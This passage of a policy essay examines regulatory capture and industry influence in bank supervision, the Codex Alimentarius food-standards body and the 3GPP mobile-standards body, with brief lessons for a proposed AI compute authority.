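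*The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation* (Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) found that more people in the United States moved between regulators and banks, in both directions, when enforcement was intense. This doesn't fit well with the bargain critics often suspect, in which regulators go easy on banks and banks reward them with jobs. Lucca, Seru and Trebbi think "regulatory schooling" is a better explanation. Strict and complicated rules would make a regulator's knowledge more valuable to banks, which would give regulators a career interest in such rules.

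More recent work supports this view. Duchin and Wang (2024) traced the careers of senior American federal regulators and found that those who moved between the public and private sectors were associated with stricter enforcement and more complex rules. *In and out of revolving doors in European Union financial regulatory authorities* (2021) reports that people who move repeatedly between financial regulators and industry in Europe tend to work in law, policy and government affairs rather than in trading or sales. This is what one would expect if banks were hiring them for their knowledge of the rules.

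Stricter enforcement is hard to reconcile with a simple account of capture, but it doesn't rule out cognitive capture. An official can fine banks heavily for breaking rules and still share the banks' view of what the rules should be.

Evidence on international bodies is much more limited. In *Revolving Doors in International Financial Governance*, Seabrooke and Tsingou (2016) studied people who had worked on policy teams linked to the Basel Committee and to the International Monetary Fund's assessments of national financial systems. They describe the revolving door as "well-suspected but rarely demonstrated".

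Regulators and bankers who belong to the same circle can also come to share a view of finance without changing jobs. Tsingou (2014), in *Club governance and the making of global financial rules*, drew on more than 80 interviews to study the Group of Thirty, a private body whose members include central bankers, commercial bankers and academics. Tsingou argues that the group's prestige and record of policy work help it set agendas, build consensus and give private interests influence. In 1993, for example, it recommended value-at-risk models in a report on derivatives, and the Basel Committee accepted such models two years later. The report may have changed supervisors' minds, or supervisors and the group may both have been responding to the same new techniques.

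This could also happen outside finance. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) uses ethnographic research to argue that a cultural form of capture shaped the digital trade provisions of international trade agreements.

### When only the firm can judge a claim

Complexity can favor an industry even if regulators have no friends in it. *Regulatory Capture by Sophistication* (Hakenes and Schnabel, 2013) shows how this can happen, using a model in which a bank tries to talk a regulator out of stricter rules.

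In their numerical example, half of all banks are good and half are bad, and only the bank knows which it is. Each bank has an urn of balls, in which a green ball stands for an argument against regulation and a red ball for an argument in favor. Green balls make up 80 percent of a good bank's urn and 20 percent of a bad bank's. The bank can keep paying to draw balls until it finds a green one, and then show only that one to the regulator. A green ball is therefore weak evidence that the bank is good, because a bad bank can find one if it keeps drawing.

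A competent regulator can make this kind of cherry-picking harder by accepting only arguments above a certain level of complexity. Since the bank can't produce arguments it doesn't understand, its acceptable arguments must fall within a narrow range of complexity. Under the model's formulas, a good bank now needs about 5 draws on average to find an acceptable argument, and a bad bank about 19. Drawing is worthwhile for 99 percent of good banks but only 66 percent of bad ones. As a result, 60 percent of the banks that present an argument are good, which in the example is just enough for the regulator to leave them alone.

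A less able regulator can't tell whether many of these complex arguments are green or red. Admitting this would damage the regulator's reputation and future salary, so it approves them, including some from bad banks. The problem gets worse as banks become more sophisticated, and also because the competent regulator has set such a high standard that simple arguments anyone could check no longer count.

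The regulator in this model is bluffing and hasn't adopted the bank's beliefs, though an outsider would find it hard to tell the difference. As remedies, Hakenes and Schnabel suggest simpler rules (such as a leverage ratio), a smaller gap in skill and pay between regulators and bankers, and protection for regulators' careers.

*The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017), by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, reaches a similar conclusion without bluffing. It models an agency that can learn about an industry only by watching how a firm regulates itself. As the subject becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants. But if the agency is made more hostile to the firm, the firm invests less in regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use what it learns against the firm.

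These results are theoretical, and they depend on the regulator having no other source of expertise. A competitor, an academic or a consumer group with its own experts could expose a bad argument. In the Basel II talks, small banks had a motive to do this, but they arrived too late. Regulators may also create the complexity themselves. Foarta and Morelli (2022) show that people drafting reforms can have reasons to make them needlessly complex when the politicians above them know less about the costs.

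### The accounting board and the October 2008 rule change

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) is a private body in London whose standards govern company accounts in more than 100 countries. The European Union has required listed companies to use them since 2005.

The board depends heavily on the accounting profession. It has no power to tax, so a foundation raises its money, and the four largest audit firms (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) have long been among the biggest contributors. Many of the board's members and technical staff have come from the same firms. David Tweedie, its chairman from 2001 to 2011, had been a partner at KPMG. These conditions favor cognitive capture, but they don't show that it happened.

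The board's most notorious decision, however, went against its own thinking. The IASB favored fair-value accounting, under which a bank reports many of its assets at what they would currently sell for. When markets collapsed in 2008, this produced enormous losses. European banks complained that American rules, unlike the IASB's, let their competitors move assets out of the fair-value category in rare circumstances.

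European governments took up the complaint. On October 4, the leaders of France, Germany, Britain and Italy said that accounting rules should not put European banks at a disadvantage, and the EU's finance ministers followed three days later. The European Commission was ready to remove the disputed paragraphs from the version of the standard that applied in Europe. On October 13, the board gave in and allowed banks to reclassify some assets. It did so without first publishing a draft for comment, which its procedures normally required. The Commission wrote the change into European law two days later.

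The change also let banks backdate the move to July 1 if they acted before November. If a bond was worth 90 on July 1 and 70 at the end of September, a bank could reclassify it at the July value and leave the fall of 20 out of its profits, unless it expected the borrower not to pay. Deutsche Bank avoided more than €800 million of write-downs this way in a single quarter and reported a small pre-tax profit instead of a loss.

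The evidence of pressure is much clearer here than for Basel II, because the threat was public and the board acted within days. But the pressure came from governments acting on behalf of their banks, and cognitive capture had little to do with it. The board's shared belief in fair value, which critics saw as the dogma of a closed circle of experts, was an obstacle to what the banks wanted.

Whether this was capture in the full sense depends on whether the change served the public interest. Supporters argued that prices in a panic are a poor guide to what a bond will eventually pay, and that reporting them could push sound banks into selling. This is a reasonable argument for changing the rule. The backdating looks most like capture, because the argument only weakly supports letting banks choose a past date once they knew how prices had moved.

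### Capture or honest agreement

Regulators and firms may agree because they are both right. If an aircraft manufacturer and its regulator both believe that metal fatigue is dangerous, their agreement can be explained without capture. Even a mistaken belief that they share may be an honest error. Kwak admits that American officials before the financial crisis may have been sincerely persuaded that free financial markets were good for the public.

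The pattern of mistakes would help to tell the two apart. Honest errors should sometimes hurt the industry and sometimes help it, so a long run of errors in the industry's favor is suspicious. If regulators accept evidence against the shared view quickly from a bank but slowly from a consumer group, the source is probably influencing them more than the evidence. Researchers could test this by giving supervisors the same analysis attributed to different sources, which would avoid much of the problem of proof that Kwak describes.

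Porter (2011), in *Third time lucky or out after three strikes*, proposes another test: whether the rules are difficult for the industry and, if so, whether the industry manages to reverse them. He concludes that Basel III, on balance, served the public interest. The test is easy to apply, but it can miss cognitive capture, because an industry may accept a difficult rule that does not challenge its basic assumptions. It can also give false alarms, since some difficult rules are bad and deserve to be reversed.

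Building expertise inside the regulator has helped in some cases. In 2013 the Basel Committee published the results of an exercise in which 32 large banks estimated the risk of the same borrowers. For the most extreme banks, differences between models could move a reported capital ratio of 10 percent by as much as two percentage points in either direction. No bank could have discovered this alone, because each saw only its own model. The exercise gave the committee evidence for the limits on banks' models that it agreed in 2017.

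American supervisors had done something similar in 2009, when they tested how the 19 largest banks would cope with a deep recession. They challenged the banks' own loss estimates and concluded that ten needed $75 billion more capital between them. The Federal Reserve later built its own models for these tests, though it still relied on the banks for data. Public anger after the crisis probably contributed to this scrutiny too. The Fed had employed hundreds of economists before 2008, yet Buiter still accused it of cognitive capture, so expertise is not enough if nobody uses it to question the industry's assumptions.

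A compute authority would need this kind of expertise to judge whether AI systems are dangerous, especially since AI companies are already proposing their own measures of danger. It would probably have to recruit from those companies and struggle to keep its staff. Of those who started in American bank regulation in 1988, 88 percent were still there three years later, compared with 64 percent of those who started in 2008, according to Chicago Booth's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight*. The best educated tended to leave soonest. Lucca and colleagues warn that banning moves to industry could make recruitment even harder. The authority would be safer with at least one test simple enough for outsiders to check, like the leverage ratio that bank supervisors now have.

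## Codex Alimentarius: food companies inside and beside government delegations

Food companies attend meetings of the Codex Alimentarius Commission (Codex), which sets the world's food standards, and some of their employees sit there as members of government delegations, whereas bankers have no seat on the Basel Committee. Two United Nations agencies, the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) and the World Health Organization (WHO), founded Codex in 1963 to protect consumers' health and ensure fair practices in the food trade. Its members are 188 countries and the European Union.

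A Codex text normally goes through eight steps. The Commission approves the new work (step 1), the secretariat arranges a first draft (step 2), governments and observers comment on it (step 3), and a specialist committee discusses it (step 4). The Commission can then adopt it provisionally (step 5). After a second round of comments and committee discussion (steps 6 and 7), the Commission makes the final decision (step 8). For residues of veterinary drugs, independent scientists convened by FAO and WHO first estimate how much of the drug a person can safely consume every day for life. The Commission tries to decide by consensus, but if that fails, it can adopt a standard by a simple majority vote.

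### How voluntary standards gained force

Codex standards are voluntary, and before 1995 a government that disliked one could ignore it at little risk. That year the new World Trade Organization's (WTO) food safety agreement took effect. Klotz (2018) explains in *The Nexus between the World Trade Organization and Codex Alimentarius* that the agreement directs countries to base their food safety rules on international standards where these exist, and names Codex as the body that writes them.

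Suppose Codex allows 10 parts per billion of a drug in beef, and an importing country allows none. The importer may keep its ban, but has to justify it scientifically if an exporting country brings a case at the WTO. A country that adopts the Codex limit is presumed to comply with WTO rules. Many poorer countries copy Codex texts into their laws word for word.

This gave governments and companies a much stronger reason to attend. Klotz assembled attendance data from more than 850 committee meetings between 1963 and 2015 and found that considerably more countries and organizations took part after 1995 and sent more people. Klotz calls these results preliminary, and they don't show that the trade agreement caused the whole increase. Food rules are still a trade issue, and the WTO committee responsible for them discussed 78 topics at its November 2026 meeting, according to *Countries try to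 solve food safety trade disputes at WTO meeting* (Whitworth, 2026).

### Two ways into the room

Companies can attend Codex meetings as observers, usually through an international trade association. Observers may circulate papers, talk to delegates between sessions and speak when the chair invites them, but they can't vote.

Food companies can also join national delegations. *Who influences nutrition policy space using international trade and investment agreements?* notes that governments regularly invite people from the private sector as technical advisers. This role is more useful to a company, because an adviser can help prepare the country's position and is present when officials decide whether to give way. The head of the delegation may even let the adviser speak or vote for the country.

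A large company can be represented both on government delegations and through an industry observer. Between 2016 and 2023, Coca-Cola had people on the delegations of 16 countries at the Codex committee on food labelling, while the soft drinks industry's international association attended every meeting as an observer.

### Labels on the front of the packet

In 2016 that committee began discussing front-of-pack nutrition labels, such as traffic lights or the octagonal "high in sugar" warnings that many Latin American countries require. Companies had an interest in the result because a warning may put buyers off. Governments that proposed mandatory front-of-pack labels faced objections at the WTO almost every time, and the objectors often asked whether the labels were consistent with Codex.

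Boatwright, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Politics of Food Regulation and Public Health*, used attendance lists from the committee's five meetings between 2016 and 2023 to sort participants by the kind of organization they came from. On average, industry held 16.1 percent of the places on government delegations, health ministries held 13.5 percent, and civil society groups held 0.9 percent, or about two people per meeting.

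Another 59.8 percent came from government bodies other than health ministries. Boatwright and colleagues treat this as a sign that trade mattered more than health. That inference is shaky because the category includes food and drug agencies as well as ministries of agriculture and commerce, and consumer protection is a large part of many food and drug agencies' work.

The imbalance was much greater among observers. In the study's abstract, industry makes up 84.2 percent of observers and public health groups 12.2 percent. In the main text, the shares are 63.1 and 9.1 percent, with intergovernmental organizations making up the rest. The article doesn't explain the difference, but industry outnumbered public health groups by about seven to one in both sets of figures.

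At a typical meeting, six countries gave industry at least half of their delegation places. Costa Rica, Malaysia and Mozambique were each represented by industry alone at least once, and Costa Rica also co-chaired the working group on the guidelines with New Zealand.

Industry groups mostly accepted that there should be guidelines, but argued about what the labels would say. They wanted positive messages such as "low in salt", and called "high in" warnings alarmist, misleading and unfair to particular foods. They also said differing national labels would hinder trade, and that consumers should be free to choose. Makers of special dietary products asked for exemptions. Consumer groups replied that a positive message can give a sugary product a "health halo", and that no company would volunteer to print a warning on its own food. Governments were split, with 12 in favor of including warnings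 and 14, among them the EU, against.

The guidelines, adopted in 2021, were less favourable to industry than the attendance lists would suggest. *Policy implications of Codex Alimentarius guidelines on nutrition labelling* (Shats, Berasi and colleagues, 2025) calls them "an important victory for public health". The guidelines say that labels may be voluntary or mandatory, and that scientifically valid consumer research should support their format. They also say that governments should lead the work "in consultation with" companies and others, where earlier drafts had called for "collaboration". The committee rejected an EU proposal that labels be "objective and non-discriminatory", wording that opponents of warning labels could have quoted at the WTO.

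Boatwright and colleagues are more pessimistic, concluding that rich countries and corporations disproportionately influenced the guidelines. Some details fit that conclusion, since consumer groups did not get an explicit endorsement of warning labels and countries may exempt some special dietary foods. But the study sorted governments into commercial and public health camps by the arguments they used, so it can't show that any government held its view because of a company.

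Shats works for UNICEF, which argued the public health side in the negotiations, and may be inclined to see the result as a win. Still, the specific wording changes support Shats's reading better than the more pessimistic one. The result is hard to judge because both sides had asked for broad principles and could plausibly claim to have got them. Public health groups wanted room for countries to require warnings, and the dairy industry's association wanted a text that was "not too specific".

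Industry also had a head start. In the first working group, 14 observers represented the food industry and four represented consumers or public health. One consumer association complained in 2016 that many governments' nutrition specialists had stayed away because nothing on the agenda mentioned nutrition; front-of-pack labels were listed under "Other Business and Future Work". The health groups organized as the talks went on and, unlike the small banks in the Basel II talks, did so in time to change the text.

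### Milk formula for babies and toddlers

Companies are even more prominent in the committee on nutrition and special dietary foods, which writes the standards for baby formula. From 2015 to 2019, industry supplied 28.5 percent of the committee's government delegates, health ministries 21.9 percent, and civil society groups 1.1 percent. Industry also made up 70.8 percent of the observers, compared with 13.8 percent for non-governmental organizations independent of industry.

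The true share of delegates from industry is probably higher. At one meeting, Vietnam listed 11 delegates without naming their employers. An internet search identified five of them as industry staff, which brought the industry total to 12 of Vietnam's 21 delegates.

From 2009 to 2019, private interests made up 42 percent of all participants, including both delegates and observers. They were concentrated among the countries that attended most often. Of the 37 members that attended at least nine of the committee's 11 sessions, 30 brought people from the private sector. On average, these people filled 72.8 percent of the places on the French delegation and 59.4 percent on the Swiss one. Nestlé belongs to all 22 member associations of the observer organization that represents baby food makers. Nestlé employees also sat on national delegations, including those of Switzerland and Kenya.

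During these years the committee was revising its standard for follow-up formula, which companies sell for babies over six months and, in a separate category, for children aged one to three. The longest argument was about "cross-promotion", in which a company that may not advertise infant formula gives its toddler milk almost the same name and packaging and advertises that instead.

At one stage, the draft banned cross-promotion by name. The United States objected that Codex had never defined the term and that it might create barriers to trade. In 2019, 11 delegations that had supported the ban, including Kenya, Norway and Switzerland, agreed to drop the term "in the spirit of compromise". But the committee kept a ban on cross-promotional images, text, statements and numbers on formula for babies of 6 to 12 months, so companies had much less freedom with these products than they wanted.

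They did worse on sugar. The baby food association, the United States, Australia and New Zealand opposed restrictions on sweet-tasting ingredients in the product for children aged one to three, but the committee prohibited added sucrose and fructose and capped carbohydrates other than lactose at 2.5 grams per 100 kilocalories.

The industry was divided on protein. Dairy producers wanted a high maximum, while the baby food association argued that a minimum of 1.65 grams per 100 kilocalories was enough. For older babies, the committee settled on a range of 1.8 to 3.0 grams, replacing the old range of 3.0 to 5.5, so neither group got what it wanted. The Commission adopted the revised standard in November 2023, after more than ten years of talks, according to FAO's *The fire must start within the countries*.

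### Whether presence changes outcomes

Codex's standard reply to complaints about industry, given on its web page *Does industry have a strong say in Codex?*, is that observers contribute expert views and technical knowledge, but delegations nominated by governments take the final decisions. This is a fair answer about observers, but it doesn't address company employees who are members of those delegations.

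The point about knowledge is also partly right, because companies know what is in their products and what a new limit would cost, and a small country may have nobody else to ask. But the knowledge they offer can be selective. In the formula talks, six countries argued for a higher carbohydrate limit by citing an expert report that formula makers had helped fund.

If industry delegates controlled their governments' positions, delegations that included them should have behaved differently from the rest. In the debate over cross-promotion, 21 delegations with at least one industry member took a side, and 15 of them (71 percent) took the commercial side. Of the 20 delegations with no industry members, 8 (40 percent) did. The gap is sizable, even though the numbers are small.

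The gap does not show that the delegates caused it. A country that exports a lot of milk powder is more likely to include dairy companies in its delegation, and it would probably worry about trade barriers even without them there. There are also exceptions. The EU had no industry delegates and often took the commercial side. Switzerland, with its heavily private delegation, supported limits on added sugar and at first supported the ban on cross-promotion. Burkina Faso and Mali gave up on the term "cross-promotion" in a year when only government ministries represented them.

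Companies' presence clearly shapes the discussion, since delegates hear the industry's case much more often than the other side's. Its effect on the final texts looks smaller than the headcounts imply, but it could still be considerable, because nobody knows how strict the texts would have been if the companies had stayed away. Companies may also have their greatest influence at home, before the delegation leaves, and attendance lists would not record that. The interview study *Global Governance of Front-of-Pack Nutrition Labelling* concludes that industry exercises influence at both national and global levels, through relationships, knowledge and resources.

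The industry's action at Codex is very well documented, but the shift away from the public interest is patchy in these two cases. By Carpenter and Moss's test, "influence" therefore describes the cases better than "capture".

### The ractopamine vote

Governments sometimes openly promote an industry's interests. Ractopamine is a feed additive that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The United States, Brazil and Canada wanted a Codex limit for its residues in meat because their farmers used it. China and the EU, which together produced and ate most of the world's pork, banned it. A Codex limit would make such bans easier to challenge at the WTO.

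The scientists advising Codex had assessed ractopamine several times, most recently in 2010, and proposed limits they considered safe. The EU's food safety agency had strongly criticized the underlying data in 2009. With no consensus in sight, the Commission decided in 2011, by 68 votes to 59, not to vote on the limits (Alemanno and Capodieci, 2012, *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, notes).

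A year later in Rome, Ghana asked for a vote and the EU asked for a secret ballot. The Commission agreed to the secret ballot by 92 to 41, voted 68 to 64 to go ahead, and adopted the limits by 69 to 67. The US Department of Agriculture's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012) gives these figures. WHO's *UN food safety body sets limits on veterinary growth promoting drug* confirms the final count and adds that seven countries abstained. If one supporter had voted against the limits, they would have failed on a tie.

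Exporting states and their industries worked for the same result. Eight of the 24 members of the American delegation came from outside government, and American cattle and feed associations celebrated the vote. Taiwan, which had also refused meat with any trace of the drug, moved the following month to allow residues in imported beef, though the timing doesn't prove the vote was the reason.

Even so, this is weak evidence of great-power capture. China and the EU are great powers in the food trade, and they lost. Fair trade is part of Codex's mandate, and the limits followed the advice of its own experts. Codex's limit of 10 parts per billion in beef and pork muscle was also stricter than the American limits of 30 for beef and 50 for pork, according to Food Safety News' *Codex Adopts Ractopamine Limits for Beef and Pork*. However, because the ballot was secret, nobody can check whether a government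 that voted yes had come under pressure.

The narrow result alarmed both sides. Consumers International, a federation of consumer groups, feared that Codex was turning into "another politicized global body". Agence Europe's *Council concerned at authorisation for Ractopamine* (2012) reported that EU farm ministers deplored the use of a simple majority. Even the Americans, who had won, said voting should remain a rare exception.

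Consensus seems to have suffered lasting damage mainly over drugs of this kind. At the same 2012 session, the EU opposed even a scientific evaluation of zilpaterol, another growth promoter, saying it would block consensus on any limit. The evaluation went ahead and found no safety concerns, and the EU's own agency agreed. The limits still stalled in 2021, as USDA (2021) complained. In 2022 the Commission voted to move them to step 5 but refused to let them skip to step 8. It adopted them in November 2023 by 88 votes to 49, with 11 abstentions, according to Food Safety News' *Codex adopts standards on E. coli, remote audits and growth promoter* (2023).

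Codex could take a decade over zilpaterol because every country kept its own rules in the meantime. Buterin's proposal would not allow such a delay, because large AI hardware would need new signatures every week to keep running. If one of the three signing bodies decided by consensus, any of its members could shut down this hardware worldwide by objecting, or threaten to do so to get something else in return. A majority vote would remove that threat, but a result like 69 to 67 would be an uncomfortable basis for such a large decision.

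### Rules on conflicts of interest

FAO and WHO have policies to keep the scientists who advise Codex independent. The delegates who make the decisions face much looser requirements, because each government decides who sits on its delegation. During the labelling talks, some observers asked for explicit safeguards against conflicts of interest when countries design their own labels. The committee instead relied on the words "government led" and "consultation", which its chair said recognized that governments could adopt such safeguards. The text does not require governments to adopt them.

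Boatwright and colleagues propose that governments keep company representatives off their delegations, or at least include far fewer of them, and send more health officials and public interest groups instead. The exclusion of tobacco companies from health negotiations is a precedent. Food is a harder case, because people need to eat and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. A ban would also leave companies free to lobby ministries at home.

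Helping delegates who could counter industry to attend may do more good. Codex has a trust fund to help poorer countries take part, but in its first 12 years it raised only $18 million of the $40 million it sought. Requiring every delegate to name an employer would cost even less, and would at least have saved researchers from having to find out who employed 11 of Vietnam's delegates.

A compute authority run by states would need both measures early on, because governments short of experts would be tempted to fill their delegations with chip makers' engineers.

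## 3GPP: mobile phone standards written by member companies

The Third Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) writes the specifications for 4G and 5G mobile networks. Its member companies vote in their own names, whereas a food company can vote at Codex only if a government lets it speak for the country.

3GPP is a joint project of seven regional standards organizations, two from Japan and one each from China, Europe, India, South Korea and the United States. A company that belongs to one of them can join 3GPP as an individual member. IEEE ComSoc's *ABI Research* explains that 3GPP's specifications have no legal standing until a regional organization adopts them as its own standards. The United Nations telecom agency, where governments set the standards, also endorses some of them. 3GPP's rules discourage the regional organizations from changing the technical content, so there is much less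 room to weaken a standard during adoption than there is with bank capital rules.

3GPP divides its work among three large groups, which cover the radio link, the core network and the overall system. Each has several working groups, where company engineers present, debate and revise written proposals. A new project needs the support of at least four members.

### The arithmetic of a 71 percent vote

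The working procedures of 3GPP (2026) require every group to try first to reach consensus, which doesn't mean unanimity but that no important part of the membership keeps up its opposition on a matter of substance. If only a small minority still objects, the chair can declare a "working agreement", which stands unless a member challenges it and forces a vote.

A proposal passes with 71 percent of the votes cast, and abstentions don't count. If members cast 200 votes, a proposal needs 142 of them, so 59 opponents can stop it. When a group has to choose between two technologies, the chair must hold a separate vote on each. If 60 percent of members vote only for the first and 40 percent only for the second, both fail, and the two sides must compromise or go without a standard.

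Each member has one vote, but a large company can hold several memberships because its subsidiaries can join separately and through different regional organizations. Since early 2024, 3GPP has limited each corporate group to 16 votes, with at most eight through any one regional organization. If 200 votes are cast, a group at the limit has 8 percent of them, while a company with one membership has 0.5 percent. Four groups at the limit could together block any proposal. The limit is less of a safeguard when turnout is low, because a vote at a meeting is valid if 30 percent of eligible members take part. If 200 members are eligible and only 60 vote, 18 votes would be enough to block a proposal, two more than one group can cast.

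3GPP members rarely vote on technology. *Elections and Technical Votes* lists fewer than 20 technical questions put to a vote between March 2021 and May 2025, compared with well over 100 elections for chairs and vice chairs. But the possibility of a vote can still influence decisions, because a company that expects to lose has a good reason to settle beforehand.

### What a company can gain

Companies mainly compete for standard-essential patents, which cover technology that every product following the standard has to use. Members should declare such patents early, and the regional organizations encourage them to offer licenses on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Companies often disagree about what is fair, and some go to court. In 2023, a court in Chongqing set worldwide royalty rates for Nokia's patents in a dispute with the Chinese phone maker Oppo.

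MLex (2026) reports that courts increasingly look at data on who owns 5G patents, so even a small change in a company's apparent share can be worth a lot of money. Suppose, with invented numbers, that phone makers sell a billion phones a year and pay patent holders $10 per phone, and a court divides the total among the holders in proportion to their shares of the essential patents. A company that raised its share from 10 to 11 percent would earn another $100 million a year.

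Companies also get a head start, because engineers who have spent two years arguing about a design can tell their colleagues what to build before the final text comes out.

### Who writes the proposals

A few of 3GPP's members do most of its technical work. The research firm Strategy Analytics studied 13 of them during Releases 15 and 16, the first two editions of the 5G specifications. According to Fierce Network's *Huawei, Ericsson, Nokia lead in 5G contributions*, these 13 wrote more than 78 percent of the 5G papers and led 77 percent of the work items and studies, although 3GPP had over 600 members. Huawei contributed the most overall, Ericsson held the most chair positions, and Nokia had the highest proportion of its papers approved.

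In a later count, published in 2023, the consultancy ABI Research found that Huawei had submitted 43,753 contributions, Ericsson 36,375 and Nokia 23,112. Huawei had also overtaken Nokia in approvals, and its 35 percent acceptance rate was the highest of the 11 companies in ABI's table. In January 2026, MLex reported that the same three companies still led in technical contributions, in the same order.

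These counts give a corrected typo the same weight as a new radio technique. In *An NLP-Driven Analysis of Technical Contributions and Governance Influence in 5G*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, Xu (2025) tried to correct for this in Release 18 by sorting proposed changes into four levels of impact. Xu used one language model to label examples, then trained another to classify the rest. Huawei, Nokia and Ericsson again ranked highest, and China led among countries.

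Xu also found that the United States often had more influence through governance posts than expected from its technical input, and sees this as a strategic focus on controlling procedure. The posts alone aren't proof of a plan, because American companies may employ many people with long experience of 3GPP.

### Does China control 3GPP through Huawei?

American politicians have worried for years that China has too much influence over technical standards, or soon will. Feldgoise and Sheehan (2021), in *How U.S. Businesses View China's Growing Influence in Tech Standards*, note that reports of manipulative behavior have added to the concern. Qualcomm, an American chip company, was among the five leading participants in defining 5G. Even so, a former congressman, Mike Rogers, complained that the United States had been "woefully absent" from the bodies defining the standard, according to IEEE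 ComSoc's *Strategy Analytics*.

These fears center on chairs, who decide when a group has reached consensus, whether to hold a vote and how to word the question. Most of them work for companies with a stake in the outcome. Baron and Kanevskaia (2021), in *Competition for Leadership Positions in Standards Development Organizations*, collected the names of chairs, vice chairs and meeting participants over two decades. Between 2014 and 2017, people living in China made up 19 percent of 3GPP participants but held only 8 percent of chair and vice chair posts. People living in Europe made up 34 percent of participants and held 59 percent of the posts. North Americans were also underrepresented, with 24 percent of participants and 17 percent of posts. This doesn't fit well with Xu's later finding about the United States, but the two studies measure influence differently, and the balance may have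 changed.

The 20 companies most active in standards work supplied 52 percent of participants but held 82 percent of the posts. Baron and Kanevskaia found that big companies buying influence was too simple an explanation for this gap. Chairs had attended an average of 50 meetings of their working group, compared with 18 for ordinary participants, and had many more patents from recent years. After the study accounted for such differences between people, and for how heavily their employers took part in standards work, working for a top-20 company no longer gave a candidate a clear advantage.

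This is reassuring only up to a point. The analysis covers just 110 appointments, so it could easily miss a modest advantage. Candidates whose employers sent more colleagues were still somewhat more likely to be chosen. Experience also costs money, since somebody has to pay an engineer to attend 50 meetings. (The research center behind the study has received funding from Qualcomm and Intel.)

The same two researchers conclude in *Global Rivalry over Leadership in ICT Standardization* (2023) that fears of a Chinese takeover of leadership posts are "still premature". They confirm that Huawei had become the largest single participant and was overrepresented among chairs, as large companies generally are. Ericsson, Nokia and Qualcomm also held many posts.

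China's share of chair and vice chair posts has grown quickly since the period the 2021 study covers. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standardization, put it at 19 percent in 2017 and 36 percent in October 2021. Even then, no single company was close to controlling the leadership. Samsung held seven posts, Huawei six, and China Mobile, Ericsson and Qualcomm four each.

3GPP has since tightened its rules. Each working group has up to three elected leaders, and since February 2025 no more than two of them may come from companies based in the same partner region. If a group has two leaders from one region for four years, it may have only one from that region for the next four. Neither limit applies if nobody else is available.

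### The 2016 contest over error-correcting codes

Radio signals pick up errors in transit, so the sender adds extra bits that help the receiver correct them. The method for generating these bits is called an error-correcting code. In 2016, a 3GPP working group had to choose codes for 5G.

Qualcomm, Samsung, Nokia and many others wanted low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes. Huawei wanted polar codes, which the Turkish professor Erdal Arikan had invented. Huawei had built up patents on them. There were other camps too. At a meeting in Lisbon in October, Ericsson, Orange, LG and several others submitted 3GPP's *WF on channel codes for NR eMBB data* (2016), which warned of "significant risk" in implementing polar codes because no commercial product used them yet.

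Chinese companies split in Lisbon rather than voting as a bloc. Only Huawei voted for polar codes alone, while most Chinese manufacturers preferred a combination of LDPC and polar codes, and Lenovo voted for LDPC, according to TechNode (2018). 3GPP chose LDPC for the data channel, which carries what people send and download. Lenovo's subsidiary Motorola Mobility also appeared among the supporters of LDPC, so one corporate group counted more than once.

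The next month, in Reno, 3GPP chose polar codes for the control channel, which carries short instructions between the phone and the network. This time Lenovo supported them. A Chinese blog post, *华为主推的Polar Code提案内容*, lists ZTE, China Mobile, Xiaomi and Oppo among the other supporters, but says the proposal also needed help from foreign companies. The voting figures support this. CircleID (2018) quotes a Chinese trade publication that put Chinese voting power at a little over 23 percent. If every member voted, a united Chinese bloc of that size would have needed another 48 percent or so of the total vote to pass a proposal. It could have blocked one by itself only if more than a quarter of the other members had stayed away or abstained.

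The split also made technical sense, because LDPC handles large amounts of data well at high speed and polar codes work well for short messages. Although Huawei lost the data channel, Light Reading calls the result a "massive win for Huawei" because of its patents, which cover technology used in every 5G phone. In a rough patent search, ABI Research found that Huawei held about 23 percent of granted polar code patents, while no company dominated LDPC.

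Huawei clearly influenced the outcome, but an allegation of capture would also have to show that users got a worse standard, and there is little sign of that. In February 2026, 3GPP's *FL summary#1 for 6G channel coding* (2026) listed both codes as the starting point for 6G. Engineers therefore seem fairly content with them, although companies that already have chips and patents based on the two codes have other reasons to keep them.

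In May 2018, Chinese internet users discovered the voting records from this contest and attacked Lenovo as unpatriotic. The company had already backed Huawei's proposal, polar codes, in Reno 18 months earlier, so Defense One (2021) is wrong to report that Lenovo's representative switched to that proposal after the backlash. But the pressure may well have affected later decisions. Sixth Tone reported that Lenovo's founder, Liu Chuanzhi, wrote to employees that Chinese companies "should be united and not torn apart by outsiders". Any Chinese company considering a vote against Huawei now knows it might face a similar backlash.

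### Subsidies and sanctions

The Chinese government helps companies pay to take part in 3GPP and rewards them for technical contributions, according to MLex. The United States has mostly left such spending to companies. The Washington think tank ITIF (2021) warns that China wants to dominate future industries through standards, and not necessarily by fair means.

Rewards for contributions probably encourage companies to file more of them, so raw counts are a poor guide to influence. But other members have approved a larger share of Huawei's contributions than of any major rival's, so padding alone can't explain Huawei's count.

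The Chinese state may have more influence through the country's three main telephone operators, which it owns. A commentator on CircleID claims that Nokia and Ericsson "do not dare oppose their largest customers". This opinion is plausible, but the commentator gives no examples. The same commentator had seen no evidence that Chinese influence had made the standards better or worse.

Export controls give the United States a blunter way to influence standards work. In 2019 it put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology. Standards meetings involve sharing technical information, so it was unclear how far Huawei could still take part. For a short time, 3GPP chairs had to make a statement about complying with American export rules, but 3GPP withdrew its position after members reacted badly.

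Baron and Kanevskaia argue that American measures like this could themselves threaten the openness of standards bodies. 3GPP's 71 percent rule prevents one country's companies from outvoting everyone else, but it can't stop a government from making it legally risky for companies to attend meetings with the largest contributor.

### Who is missing from the rivalry

Rivalry limits what any one company can do at 3GPP. Ericsson and Nokia together have submitted more papers than Huawei and had more approved. Huawei could not get its preferred code adopted for the data channel, even with a strong patent position and a government that wanted it to succeed. Each large company also employs engineers who can understand a competitor's proposal and have good reason to look for hidden drawbacks. Bank supervisors had no such experts on their side when they first studied the banks' risk models.

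Large companies can check each other only when they want different things. Many earn royalties on patents in the standard, so they have little reason to ask for a simpler one with fewer patents. Phone makers and network operators pay royalties and may object, but some of them own patents too.

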